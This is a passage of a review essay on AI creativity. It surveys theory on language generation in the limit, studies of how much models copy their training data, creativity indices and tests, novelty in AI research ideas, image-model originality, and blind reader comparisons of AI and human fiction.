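Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked what any algorithm could do with examples alone, setting aside nearly all the specifics of real models. In their game, an adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one by one, in any order. A "language" here is an infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. After each example, the algorithm has to produce a string of its own, and it is never told whether it was right. It wins if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the secret language and has not yet appeared among the examples.

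For example, suppose every candidate is an endless sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers, and the adversary reveals 5 and 11. The secret sequence could be 5, 11, 17 and so on, or 2, 5, 8, 11 and so on, or all the whole numbers. In every case it must contain 17, 23 and 29, so the algorithm can keep producing correct new numbers forever without identifying the sequence. Identifying it is much harder. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can do this for languages in general, and it is impossible even when the candidates are limited to evenly spaced sequences.

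With other lists, the examples may not guarantee that any particular new string is correct. An algorithm that goes down the list and keeps each candidate until an example contradicts it will fail if a larger set containing the right one comes first. Every example fits the larger set, so the algorithm stays with it and may keep producing wrong strings.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm moves towards smaller sets instead. At each step it keeps the candidates that fit all the examples and also lie inside every earlier candidate on the list that fits, so each one it keeps lies inside the one before. After enough examples, the secret language becomes one of the kept candidates and remains one. The algorithm looks at one more candidate at each step and always picks its string from the innermost one it has kept so far. Eventually that candidate is either the secret language or a set inside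 it, and from then on every string the algorithm picks is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this works for any list whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

So a system that learns only from examples isn't limited to repeating them, even when an opponent chooses their order. But "valid" is a weak standard here. The number 17 is new the way the next house number on a street is new. The secret language also has to be on the list from the start, so the game doesn't allow the rule changes that Boden's transformational creativity requires.

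### Covering everything or making no mistakes

Because the algorithm moves to smaller and smaller nested sets, it may end up drawing its strings from a tiny part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan described this as a tension between validity and breadth. A program that only ever writes "I am a language model" makes no mistakes, but it has too little breadth to be useful. Too much breadth resembles hallucination, where a model produces plausible falsehoods, while too little resembles mode collapse, where it produces only a few kinds of output.

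In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that this tension exists when random samples replace the adversary. They asked for an algorithm that could eventually produce every unseen string of the language and nothing outside it. For most interesting lists of candidate languages, no system that writes one token at a time can do this, and that includes every current language model. Allowing the system to miss a limited number of strings doesn't help if its set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing.

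An algorithm can still cover part of the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found one that always covers at least a fixed share, and later work raised that share to a half. No algorithm can guarantee more, even if it knows the secret language, because it takes turns with the adversary, who can get to about half the strings first.

A system can cover half of a language overall and still leave large gaps, such as a topic or style it almost never produces. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, place the strings in a space, much as embeddings do, and ask how well an algorithm covers every large region of it. For some lists of candidate languages, no algorithm can guarantee that it covers a positive share of every large region. In two or more dimensions, the algorithm that does best for one secret language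 may have to do worse for another, so its designer has to choose which to favour.

These theorems concern worst cases in endless games against an adversary, which no real model plays. They do not rule out originality, since an author can be original without being able to write every possible book. They are more relevant to sameness, because they suggest why a system that must avoid errors and learns only from good examples might produce a narrow range of output.

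Kalavasis and colleagues also found that the algorithm can achieve full breadth and validity together for any numbered list if it sees strings labelled as outside the language as well as strings inside it. They take this as support for post-training with human feedback, which trains a model to avoid certain outputs.

### Learning from a checker

Feedback also gives a model something to draw on besides existing work. The Go program AlphaGo, an older example, first learned from records of human games and then played huge numbers of games against itself. Each result gave it information about which moves win, including moves that appeared in no human record. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger than AlphaGo without using any human games. Its feedback came from the rules of Go, which determine who has won.

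In the reward stage of post-training, a program that checks sums, code or formal proofs can judge a model's answers, much as the rules of Go determine who wins a game. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Over a thousand attempts, it has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once, and the checker identifies any correct solution. Developers can then train the model to make such solutions more probable, even if no human has written them down.

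Researchers disagree about how much this training adds. The usual test counts the problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, the untrained model should catch up when *k* is large. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found this pattern in a model called Qwen3-14B. Training raised its success rate with one attempt per problem by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

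Other experiments found the opposite when models could use tools such as search. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained for three rounds scored higher in its best of two attempts than the original model did in its best of sixteen. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained agent's lead over the original model grew with the number of attempts. The agent improved mainly in how it used the information it found, and less in what it searched for.

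Differences in the models' starting points probably explain much of the conflict. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained models in a controlled setting and found real gains from reward training only on tasks that the original training had not covered heavily, and only when the practice problems were near the edge of what the model could do. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separates having the skills for a task from being able to combine them. A model might be able to carry out operations *f* and *g* separately but not *f* after *g*. Qu tested three small language models on artificial tasks that required such combinations. Some versions that could do each operation reliably still learned nothing from rewards, because they never produced a complete solution for the checker to reward. After a modest amount of training on worked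 examples of combined operations, reward training led to large gains.

Even the sceptical reading of these results leaves room for original work. A model may produce a solution once in 100,000 attempts even if that solution was not in its training data. If nobody had found it before, training the model to produce it more often would create something new. This requires a way to check the answer. Proofs and programs can be checked, but no program can verify that a novel is good. Training for creative writing therefore has to rely on the judgements of people or other models, which may favour the familiar.

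### Can a model make the jump to new premises?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts most of this, but in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) he calls language models "structurally incapable" of abduction, which is inventing an explanation for something puzzling. He grants that they are very good at induction (finding patterns in data) and are quickly mastering deduction (working out what follows from given premises). He also mentions a system that has produced verified solutions to open research questions.

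Zahavy's test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began, Newton's theory fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and would probably have kept Newton's theory and added the planet. Zahavy says Einstein got his premises from imagined physical experience, and proposes that AI would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to do the same.

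This is a good argument against the idea that fitting data is enough for every discovery, but a weaker one about what language models cannot do. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could have spotted the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism that troubled Einstein. He also thinks a current model could plausibly derive Einstein's theory from his assumptions, and that current systems could in principle find and drop a mistaken assumption by searching through sets of them. The remaining step is proposing the right assumptions in the first place. Einstein's case shows one way to do this, but a single historical case cannot rule out others.

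### Which version of the claim survives?

The strongest forms of the claim that training on existing data rules out original work are wrong. Models can produce text and pictures that are absent from their data, and Cropley's ceiling follows from a definition that would limit human authors just as much. Recombining existing material does not disqualify a work either, because the same standard would disqualify most human work.

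It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, by default, a model drawing likely words tends to produce what its training data make likely. Its plots can be stale even when many wordings are possible. Training, prompting or selection may be able to counter this tendency.

A model can use existing records to guess the result of an experiment that nobody has run, but it needs a measurement, a checker or a person to find out whether the guess is right. The same is true of a scholar who has only a library to work from. Zahavy's claim about new premises remains open, and a single clear counterexample would refute it.

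## How much do models copy, and how do they make something new?

Models can produce new work. To measure how much of their ordinary output is new, researchers search for pieces of it in the training data, or in a large collection of web text used as a substitute.

### Copied passages

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested how the chat models of that year answered everyday requests, such as writing a satire or a tutorial. It measured how much of each answer lay in strings of at least 50 characters, roughly eight words, that also appeared in ten terabytes of web text. These strings made up between 7 and 15 per cent of the text, depending on the model. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing.

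Many strings of this length are stock phrases that a person might also use. Aerni and colleagues therefore ran the same check on stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training ended. The typical human text in all three groups had no overlap. The human film reviews still had a higher average overlap than the models' reviews, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Stock phrases don't explain all of the models' overlap. When the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events that their training data covered as for later ones.

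Long copied passages are much rarer. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, studied three open base models whose complete training data they could search. They looked for copied runs of at least 50 tokens, or about 150 to 200 characters. Fewer than 1 per cent of outputs contained such a run when the models continued an everyday sentence, compared with 9 to 14 per cent when they continued the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the share ranged from 2 to 41 per cent, but most of the copied text was licences, computer code and other boilerplate. These figures may not apply to assistants, since post-training could make copying more or less common.

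A long exact match is good evidence of copying. As a control, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tests whether the models can reproduce text from four books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices, the only matches were well-known lines that the books quote, such as a Bible verse.

Finding no match is weaker evidence of originality, because these searches miss paraphrases. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models trained on altered versions of a text, which avoided the original's word sequences, still completed the original word for word. A passage can therefore be missing from the training data and still come from a single source.

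### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) used this kind of search to calculate a score in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. They suspected that much of the creativity people see in language models comes from the writers whose work is on the web, and compared a model to a DJ who mixes other people's records.

Their score, the Creativity Index, starts from the share of a text's words that do not fall inside any sequence of *L* or more words found on the web. Take the sentence "At the end of the day the lighthouse forgave him." Suppose the web contains its first six words in that order, but no other stretch of five or more words that reaches beyond them. For *L* = 5, six words count as borrowed and four as new, so the share is 0.4. It is 0.4 for *L* = 6 as well. For *L* = 7 there is no match, so the share is 1. The Index adds up these shares over a range of lengths:

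Creativity Index = Σ uniq(*L*)

The sentence scores 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.8 over lengths 5 to 7. A text made of long borrowed pieces scores lower, because its share stays small until *L* is large.

Checking every sequence in a 500-word text would take about 125,000 searches, but the researchers' method, DJ Search, needs at most 1,000. It finds the longest match that starts at the first word, then the longest that starts at the second, and so on. If words 1 to 9 appear together on the web, so do words 2 to 9, so the program only has to check whether that match extends to word 10. It can also count close paraphrases as matches by measuring the distance between the embeddings of the words in two sequences.

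Lu and colleagues gave each model the first sentence of a human text and asked it to write a passage of a novel, a poem or a speech. They checked the results against 900 million web documents, and did the same for published human work after removing its own copies and quotations from the collection. The people scored higher in every comparison:

| What the researchers compared | How much higher the human writers scored |
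|---|---|
| Novels, exact matches only | 52% |
| Poems, exact matches only | 31% |
| Speeches, exact matches only | 115% |
| Novels, exact matches and close paraphrases | 103% |
| Novels, GPT-4 only, checked against text by other models | 30% |

GPT-4 needed a different check because its training data were newer than the web collection. In that check, GPT-4's writing resembled other models' writing more than human writing did, which is not the same as copying from the web.

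Post-training with human preferences lowered the models' scores by 30 per cent when only exact matches counted, and by 9 per cent when paraphrases counted too. So it seems to have made their wording more conventional but changed their content less.

All the models are now old, and the human writers were mostly professionals, so the gap is weak evidence of how a current model compares with an ordinary person. The Index also reflects differences in style. *The Hunger Games* scored 35 per cent higher than *Twilight*, a larger gap than that between the human poets and the models.

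### Unusual wording and new ideas

*Death of the Novel(ty)* found that rare wording predicts creativity poorly. In the study, 26 professional writers made 8,618 ratings of phrases from short pieces of fiction by people and models. A phrase counted as creative if it made sense, fitted its context and seemed original. Among the quarter of phrases with the rarest wording, about 91 per cent of the ratings were not "creative". Only 7 per cent of all the ratings marked a phrase as original, so choosing phrases with rare wording improved the odds of finding a creative one only a little.

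Conversely, about a quarter of the creative phrases used more common wording than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a rater praised for showing the narrator's emotional distance. GPT-5 wrote of someone who said blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is almost certainly rare wording but did not fit the passage. In the open models' stories, but not in the human ones, the rarer a phrase's wording was, the less likely it was to fit.

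Counting word sequences still helps find copied text, but it misses ideas that a model has taken and reworded.

### Borrowed research ideas

Research proposals are a good place to look for borrowed ideas, because a specialist can compare the proposed method with published ones. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, describes an early study by Si and colleagues (2024) in which experts rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones, with no significant difference in feasibility.

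Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts in language technology to assume that each of 50 documents was plagiarised and to look for the source. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the documents using Si and colleagues' method, four were examples that Si's team had published, and ten were papers by an automated system called The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely novel proposal, to 5, for one whose method matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A 4 meant that a large part of the method mixed two or three earlier methods. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to check the high scores.

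Those authors confirmed a 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 per cent. Including six more cases in which the authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36 per cent. The experts considered only two documents completely novel. One published example, on measuring a language model's uncertainty, followed a 2023 paper step by step but renamed its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The experts in the 2024 study had not noticed the similarity.

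Telling people to assume plagiarism may make them see too much of it. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered four of the scores by two points or more, and the 24 per cent figure takes those changes into account. A bigger problem is that the study had no human proposals for comparison. Researchers constantly adapt one another's methods, and experts who searched human proposals the same way would find some borrowing too. Gupta and Pruthi give strong evidence that readers who aren't looking for sources overrate the novelty of AI proposals, but the results don't show that models borrow more than people do.

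Software cannot yet replace experts at detecting disguised copying. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then tested whether language models could detect them. Given a copy and its source, the models recognised about 89 per cent of the pairs. When the models had to find the source through an academic search engine, one caught 51 per cent and the other 69 per cent. A commercial plagiarism checker and a specialised research tool were each tested on 36 of the copies and caught none.

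More recent studies often don't search for sources the models may have copied. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts rated research plans from multi-step AI systems. The plans averaged 4.0 out of 5 for novelty in AI and climate research and 3.2 in chemistry and biotechnology. Nobody checked the plans for plagiarism, so these ratings could be too high for the same reason as the 2024 ones.

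Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, examined what was new in 219,655 AI-generated research ideas. They gave AI systems sets of five related papers from 12 fields and told them to propose something novel. Another language model then separated each idea into a research question and one or more methods. Only 10.5 per cent of the ideas posed a question absent from the five papers, while 90.4 per cent brought in a new method. Most of the ideas therefore applied a new method to an existing question. New questions were more common in sociology and business.

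The 90.4 per cent figure is generous, because a method can be missing from the five papers and still be standard elsewhere. The ideas also stayed closer to the five papers than later human work did, with an average distance of 0.32 against 0.41. This comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, because they had to build on the five papers, while a human paper qualified if it cited just one, perhaps in passing. Four of the five language models were fairly small, and the fifth was GPT-5.4, so the results may not hold for today's best systems.

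### How an image model makes a picture it never saw

Image models offer a clearer view of how new work arises, because Kamb and Ganguli give a formula for each step. Take first the perfect model, which can only reproduce its training pictures. Call the noisy picture *x*, the training pictures *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, and the amount of noise left σ². Leaving out a rescaling, a perfect model moves *x* at each step in the direction

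[*w₁*(*x₁* − *x*) + *w₂*(*x₂* − *x*) + …] ÷ σ²

Each weight *w* is the probability that the noise hides that particular training picture, and it is proportional to exp(−|*x* − *xᵢ*|² ÷ 2σ²).

Suppose there are two training pictures, at squared distances of 8 and 12 from *x*. When σ² is 1, their weights are 88 and 12 per cent, so both influence *x*. When σ² has fallen to 0.25, the same distances give the nearer picture a weight of 99.97 per cent. The other picture then has almost no influence, and the remaining steps reproduce the nearer one.

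A network that uses only a small patch around each pixel does this calculation separately for every pixel. It compares patches instead of whole pictures, so it produces a mosaic.

In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, one training picture is all black and the other all white. A perfect model could draw only those two. A model that uses only the three-by-three block around each pixel can draw any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its block. Stripes two pixels wide are allowed, since six of the nine pixels in any black pixel's block are black, but a single black pixel on a white background is not. Any picture with both colours is new, because each training picture has only one.

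To apply their theory to real networks, Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch sizes that trained networks use and found that they shrink as the noise clears. Early on, large patches set the layout. By the end, patches less than about five pixels wide fill in details. The theory's close match with trained networks, typically 0.94 or better for the best type, depends on using these sizes.

For the network with attention, the patch theory's predictions had a typical match of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for predictions that assumed the network reproduced training pictures. The network's picture often resembled the predicted mosaic, but with a recognisable object in front of a smoother background. The patch theory therefore explains part of what such networks do, and Kamb and Ganguli leave the role of attention to future work. The theory also does not cover text prompts, which commercial image generators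 follow.

Different models can also produce the same new picture. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) notes that separately trained image models often turn the same starting noise into nearly identical pictures, even when they learned from parts of a collection that share no pictures. A picture may therefore be absent from the training data and still be what another model would have made. Users seldom see this because each request normally starts from fresh noise.

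### Planning a punchline

An image model works on the whole picture at every step, whereas a language model has to choose the start of a sentence before it reaches the end. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, illustrate the difficulty with the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The word "sneakers" comes last, but the person who invents the riddle has to think of it early because it connects shoes with spies. The researchers call this hidden planning a leap of thought.

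It is hard to check whether a real joke is original, so researchers built four toy tasks that a computer can score. Two of them imitate Boden's combinational creativity. In one, the model learns a hidden family tree of symbols from examples and must name two siblings followed by their parent, just as "shoes" and "spies" come before "sneakers". In the other, it must name three points that are all linked in a hidden network. The other two tasks imitate exploratory creativity. In these, the model writes a jumbled list of links that must form a circle or a line when sorted. A model's score is the share of its answers that obey the rule, do not appear in the training examples and do not repeat one another. If 70 out of 100 answers obey the rule, but 30 of those are copies and another 10 are repeats, the score is 0.3.

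In ordinary training, a model learns to predict each word from the correct earlier words. In the family-tree task, it sees both siblings before the parent, so it only has to learn to name the parent they share. This shortcut never teaches it to choose a parent first, so it has to learn pair by pair which symbols can follow each sibling. With 100 parents who have 10 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but 9,000 ordered pairs of siblings. A model trained this way needs far more examples, and the models that Nagarajan and colleagues tested mostly failed by repeating the examples they had.

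The researchers also trained a model partly by making it predict all the words of an answer without seeing the earlier ones, which removes the shortcut. On the family-tree and network tasks, a medium-sized model trained this way scored nearly five times as high as it did after ordinary training, and it copied much less. Much smaller models gained little or nothing. Diffusion models for text, which start with every word blanked out and fill in the whole answer over several steps, did better than ordinarily trained models on all four tasks.

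They also tried adding randomness to the input instead of relying on the random choice of each word. They placed a string of random characters, called a seed, before every training example, and a new seed before each request. The model then gave varied answers even when the program always took the most probable word. In their tests, seeds did as well as adjusting the temperature, and sometimes better. Without seeds, the larger model scored almost nothing at any temperature they tried because it kept giving the same few answers.

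They tentatively suggest that a seed lets the model settle on one plan, such as "sneakers", at the start. Without a seed, they think, the model has to allow for every possible plan each time it chooses a word. They say they do not fully understand why arbitrary characters work. Seeds made the answers more varied but did not reduce copying. The models also needed special training to use seeds, so these results do not show that adding random characters to an ordinary prompt would help.

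In the toy tasks, the model only has to produce new examples of a rule it has already seen, which is a much easier kind of novelty than a good joke requires. On a real task, summarising news articles, predicting several words at once increased variety only slightly, and not always.

Nagarajan and colleagues also did not test models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as many current assistants do. Such a model could write down "sneakers", list things connected with the word, and then compose the question, which would remove much of the difficulty. They doubt this is efficient when there are very many possible plans, because the model might have to write out the candidates one by one.

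## How do models compare with people on creativity tests and in fiction?

To compare models with people, researchers have mostly used two short psychological tests of divergent thinking. Companies often call each new model more creative than the last, but Jay Olson, a psychologist who helped develop the newer test, says in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that there is "no robust metric for assessing that". He thought the test might serve as one.

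### Two short tests

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible. People take about two minutes over it, according to *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models* (2024). A program usually scores the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. It looks up an embedding for each word, works out the cosine similarity of every pair, and calculates

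DAT score = 100 × (1 − average cosine similarity)

Seven words with an average similarity of 0.2 would score 80. "Shoes" and "soccer" are closely related, which lowers the score, while "rosemary" and "prickle" raise it. Most people score between 50 and 100.

In the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), test takers list unusual uses for a common object. Using a brick as a paperweight, for example, earns more credit than building a house with it. Researchers may count the ideas and the categories they fall into, and rate how original the ideas are. Scoring originality used to require human raters, but many recent studies use a program such as OpenScoring, in which a language model estimates the rating.

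Divergent thinking tests are a weak guide to creativity even in people. A meta-analysis cited in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* found an average correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and other measures of creativity. This was the strongest correlation for any personal trait in the meta-analysis, but it accounts for only about 7 per cent of the differences between people on those measures.

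### Models against 100,000 people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on the DAT. The people came from five English-speaking countries, mostly the United States. There were equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers in each of five age groups. They had heard about the test from the news, social media or friends and taken it on its official website, so they were probably more interested in creativity than most people. Each model took the test 500 times, starting afresh each time.

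GPT-4 and several other models released up to June 2025 scored above the average person, while Gemini Pro scored about average. GPT-4 did best at a high temperature, where its mean score of 85.6 was higher than 72 per cent of people's scores. Every model scored lower when asked only for "a list of 10 words", so the high scores were not just a side effect of how models pick words.

No model reached the average score of the more creative half of the people, and the top quarter and top tenth were further ahead. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude that fears of AI soon replacing creative professionals are premature. Lists of nouns are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the comparison also favors the people. The researchers chose the top people by their scores on this same test, which favors those who got lucky, but they averaged each model over all its attempts. If the scores followed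 a bell curve, the mean of the top half would also sit at about the 79th percentile, so a model could beat three people in four and still fall short of it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result when they gave the DAT to about 10,000 people and nine models. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), which interviewed two of the researchers, reports that both groups averaged about 79. People's scores ran from around 35 to 95, while the models' stayed between 70 and 85.

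### Have newer models pulled ahead?

Newer models have not improved on the DAT. For *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Jennifer Haase, Paul Hanel and Sebastian Pokutta gave the test 100 times to each of 14 models in February 2025 and ranked the results against those of 8,907 people. Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and a test version of Grok did best, and their average list beat about 82 per cent of the people. GPT-4o's average list beat only 43 per cent, although a 2023 study had put its predecessor, GPT-4, at about 83 per cent.

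*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 700 times each. A comparison group of 26,585 people averaged 80.9. Equations fitted to the scores imply averages of about 77 for the five OpenAI models, 79 for the two Claude models and 83 for Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model. On the fitted curve, scores rise with model size up to about 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), then fall. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, so the study used estimates, but the pattern held without those models.

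Whether a model scores higher than the average person can depend on which people the researchers recruited. GPT-4o averaged 77.3 in Haase and colleagues' tests, slightly above the average of 77.0 for the people in the 2024 study but below the averages of 79 for Wang and colleagues' group and 80.9 for Zhuo and colleagues' group.

### Are outstanding answers rare?

Haase and colleagues also gave the 14 models the AUT with everyday objects and had OpenScoring rate the answers. Every model beat the average person, with mean scores between the 66th and 78th percentiles. But only 3 of 1,061 responses, or 0.28 per cent, reached the level of the top tenth of people. The researchers conclude that people are about 36 times as likely as the models to produce an idea at that level.

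The figure probably describes whole lists of ideas rather than single ideas. Haase and colleagues asked for 100 uses at a time, so 14 models would have produced many thousands of ideas, far more than the 1,061 responses counted. If each list got one overall score that works roughly like an average, a list with five brilliant uses and 95 ordinary ones would look ordinary. People in these tests usually write much shorter lists, so their scores vary more. The comparison group also had only 151 people, so about 15 of them set the standard for the top tenth. The result shows that a model's list was usually good and almost never exceptional as a whole, but not how many exceptional ideas the lists contained.

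On the DAT, the same models' lists scored anywhere from below almost everyone's to above 99.8 per cent of people's. Even GPT-4.5, which averaged around the 75th percentile, scored below the average person in 6 of its 100 attempts. A study that tests a model only once could therefore make it look much more or less creative than it usually is.

### CREATE and links between real things

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) consider both tests too easy for language models, which don't have the memory limits that make the tests hard for people. Their own test, CREATE, has 931 questions. For each one, the model has to find as many good connections as possible between two real things, such as the actor Dakota Johnson and a fantasy or science-fiction film. Each connection is a chain of facts, such as one that runs through Antonio Banderas, who was once Johnson's stepfather. Other questions are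 about politicians, sports teams, genes and medicines.

A chain scores well if its links are specific. Very few people could be Johnson's stepfather, so that link is strong, but millions share her nationality. Another language model estimates how many people or things could fill each link. Ten or fewer earns 5 points, and 5,000 or more earns 1. The chain gets the score of its weakest link, or nothing if any link is false. CREATE then adds up the chains in a list:

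score = Σ γⁱ⁻¹ *qᵢ dᵢ*

Here *qᵢ* is the quality of chain number *i*, and *dᵢ* is its distance from the most similar chain already counted, adjusted so that a paraphrase gets almost 0 and a clearly different chain gets 1. γ, between 0 and 1, represents a user's patience in reading down the list. Suppose a model gives three chains, each of quality 4, and the third only rewords the first. With γ at 1, the score is about 8, because the third chain adds almost nothing. With γ at 0.5, the second chain counts half, so the score is about 6.

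The best models scored about 18 with full patience, roughly the score for four or five strong and quite different chains. GPT-5.5 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. Some other advanced models did badly for reasons that have little to do with imagination. Gemini 3.1 Pro left out answers that might have been false, and Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have reasoned too briefly to find many chains. A larger reasoning budget helped GPT-5-mini a lot but helped the open model gpt-oss-120b little or not at all. Adding "be creative" to the prompt changed little, and different models mostly found similar chains.

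Two of the researchers who helped to design CREATE rated the creativity of the answers to 105 questions, and their average ratings correlated moderately (0.55) with the CREATE score. In a sample of links that the fact-checking model rejected, only 52 per cent were really false. It rejected a link between the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann, for example, because it failed to identify a musician called McPhail. Such mistakes tend to lower the scores of obscure answers, which are often the most original. Wadhwa and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so CREATE can rank models against one another but cannot compare them with human trivia experts.

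### Blind comparisons of fiction

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the writers received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in one real passage. They used these to write up to 450 words with the same content in the author's style. Three writers imitated each author. They were paid $75 a passage and had no time limit.

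GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on a small, chosen set of texts. They bought each author's complete works as e-books and cut them into pieces of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each piece, and the researchers trained each author's copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They kept the test passages out of this training.

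The 28 writers and 516 university graduates recruited through Prolific then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In some trials, readers chose the better-written passage. In others, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style.

The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than they are. For style, the ratio among trained readers was 8.16 in favour of the fine-tuned models, but they did not pick the models' passages eight times as often. The ratio divides the odds of picking the model's passage by the odds of picking the human one. Since a reader has to pick one or the other, this squares the odds. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that the readers picked the model's passage 74 per cent of the time, or nearly three times as often as the human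 one. Converting all the ratios gives these shares:

| Share of choices that went to the model's passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned models, better written | 58% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, reports a larger shift among the trained writers, from an 82.7 per cent preference for human text to a 62 per cent preference for AI text. The two papers probably count the judgements differently, but both show a shift towards AI text.

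Trained and general readers therefore disagreed about the prompted models and agreed about the fine-tuned ones. Their written explanations help to show why. General readers often praised writing that flowed and was "easier to follow", while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, imagery and sentence structure. The trained writers also agreed with one another moderately well, but the general readers' choices matched only slightly more often than chance. Because the general readers barely agreed, their 57 per cent preference for the AI text shows a slight leaning rather than a shared judgement that it is better. In a *New York Times* quiz with more than 86,000 readers, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite in support, 54 per cent of the choices went to AI passages.

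Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing habits that trained writers disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-written and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the higher a passage's AI-detection score, the less often the trained writers chose it, and the density of clichés explained about a sixth of this effect. After fine-tuning, the link with clichés almost disappeared. The amount of an author's work available for training made no clear difference.

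This is good evidence that language models are not limited to the polite house style of chat assistants, but it is weaker evidence of originality. Each passage took its style and events from an existing author, so the models had to invent only the sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that choosing words, syntax and framing still calls for original composition, and they found little word-for-word overlap between the models' passages and the originals. But imitation is an odd way to compare models with people, since creative-writing programmes teach students to find their own voice. The trained writers also preferred the fine-tuned text on quality only fairly narrowly, with a margin of error running from about 52 to 63 per cent.

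Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which of the passages they had chosen came from a model. Many said they no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own expertise. Some decided that process and intention matter more in writing than the quality of the prose, a view close to Ted Chiang's. They came to this view after learning the results, so it may be partly a way of coping with them.

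### Scores without readers

Researchers have mostly used software to score poems and film plots. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had three models write haiku and compared them with human haiku from a poetry website. One score measured how far apart in meaning the words of a poem were, and another measured how hard the text was to compress, which shows how little it repeats itself. The human poems scored higher on both. A haiku traditionally keeps to images of nature, and the human poets strayed from nature more than the models did, so breaking the rules of the form may have raised their scores. The study did not have readers rate the quality of the poems.

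By the same two scores, human film synopses ranged more widely in meaning, but the models' were harder to compress. Zhuo and colleagues ran a similar task with different embeddings, and their equations gave the OpenAI models a slightly higher score than the human writers, about 73.1 against 72.6. Which group leads depends on the embedding and the sample of writers, so the lead is weak evidence of who writes better synopses.

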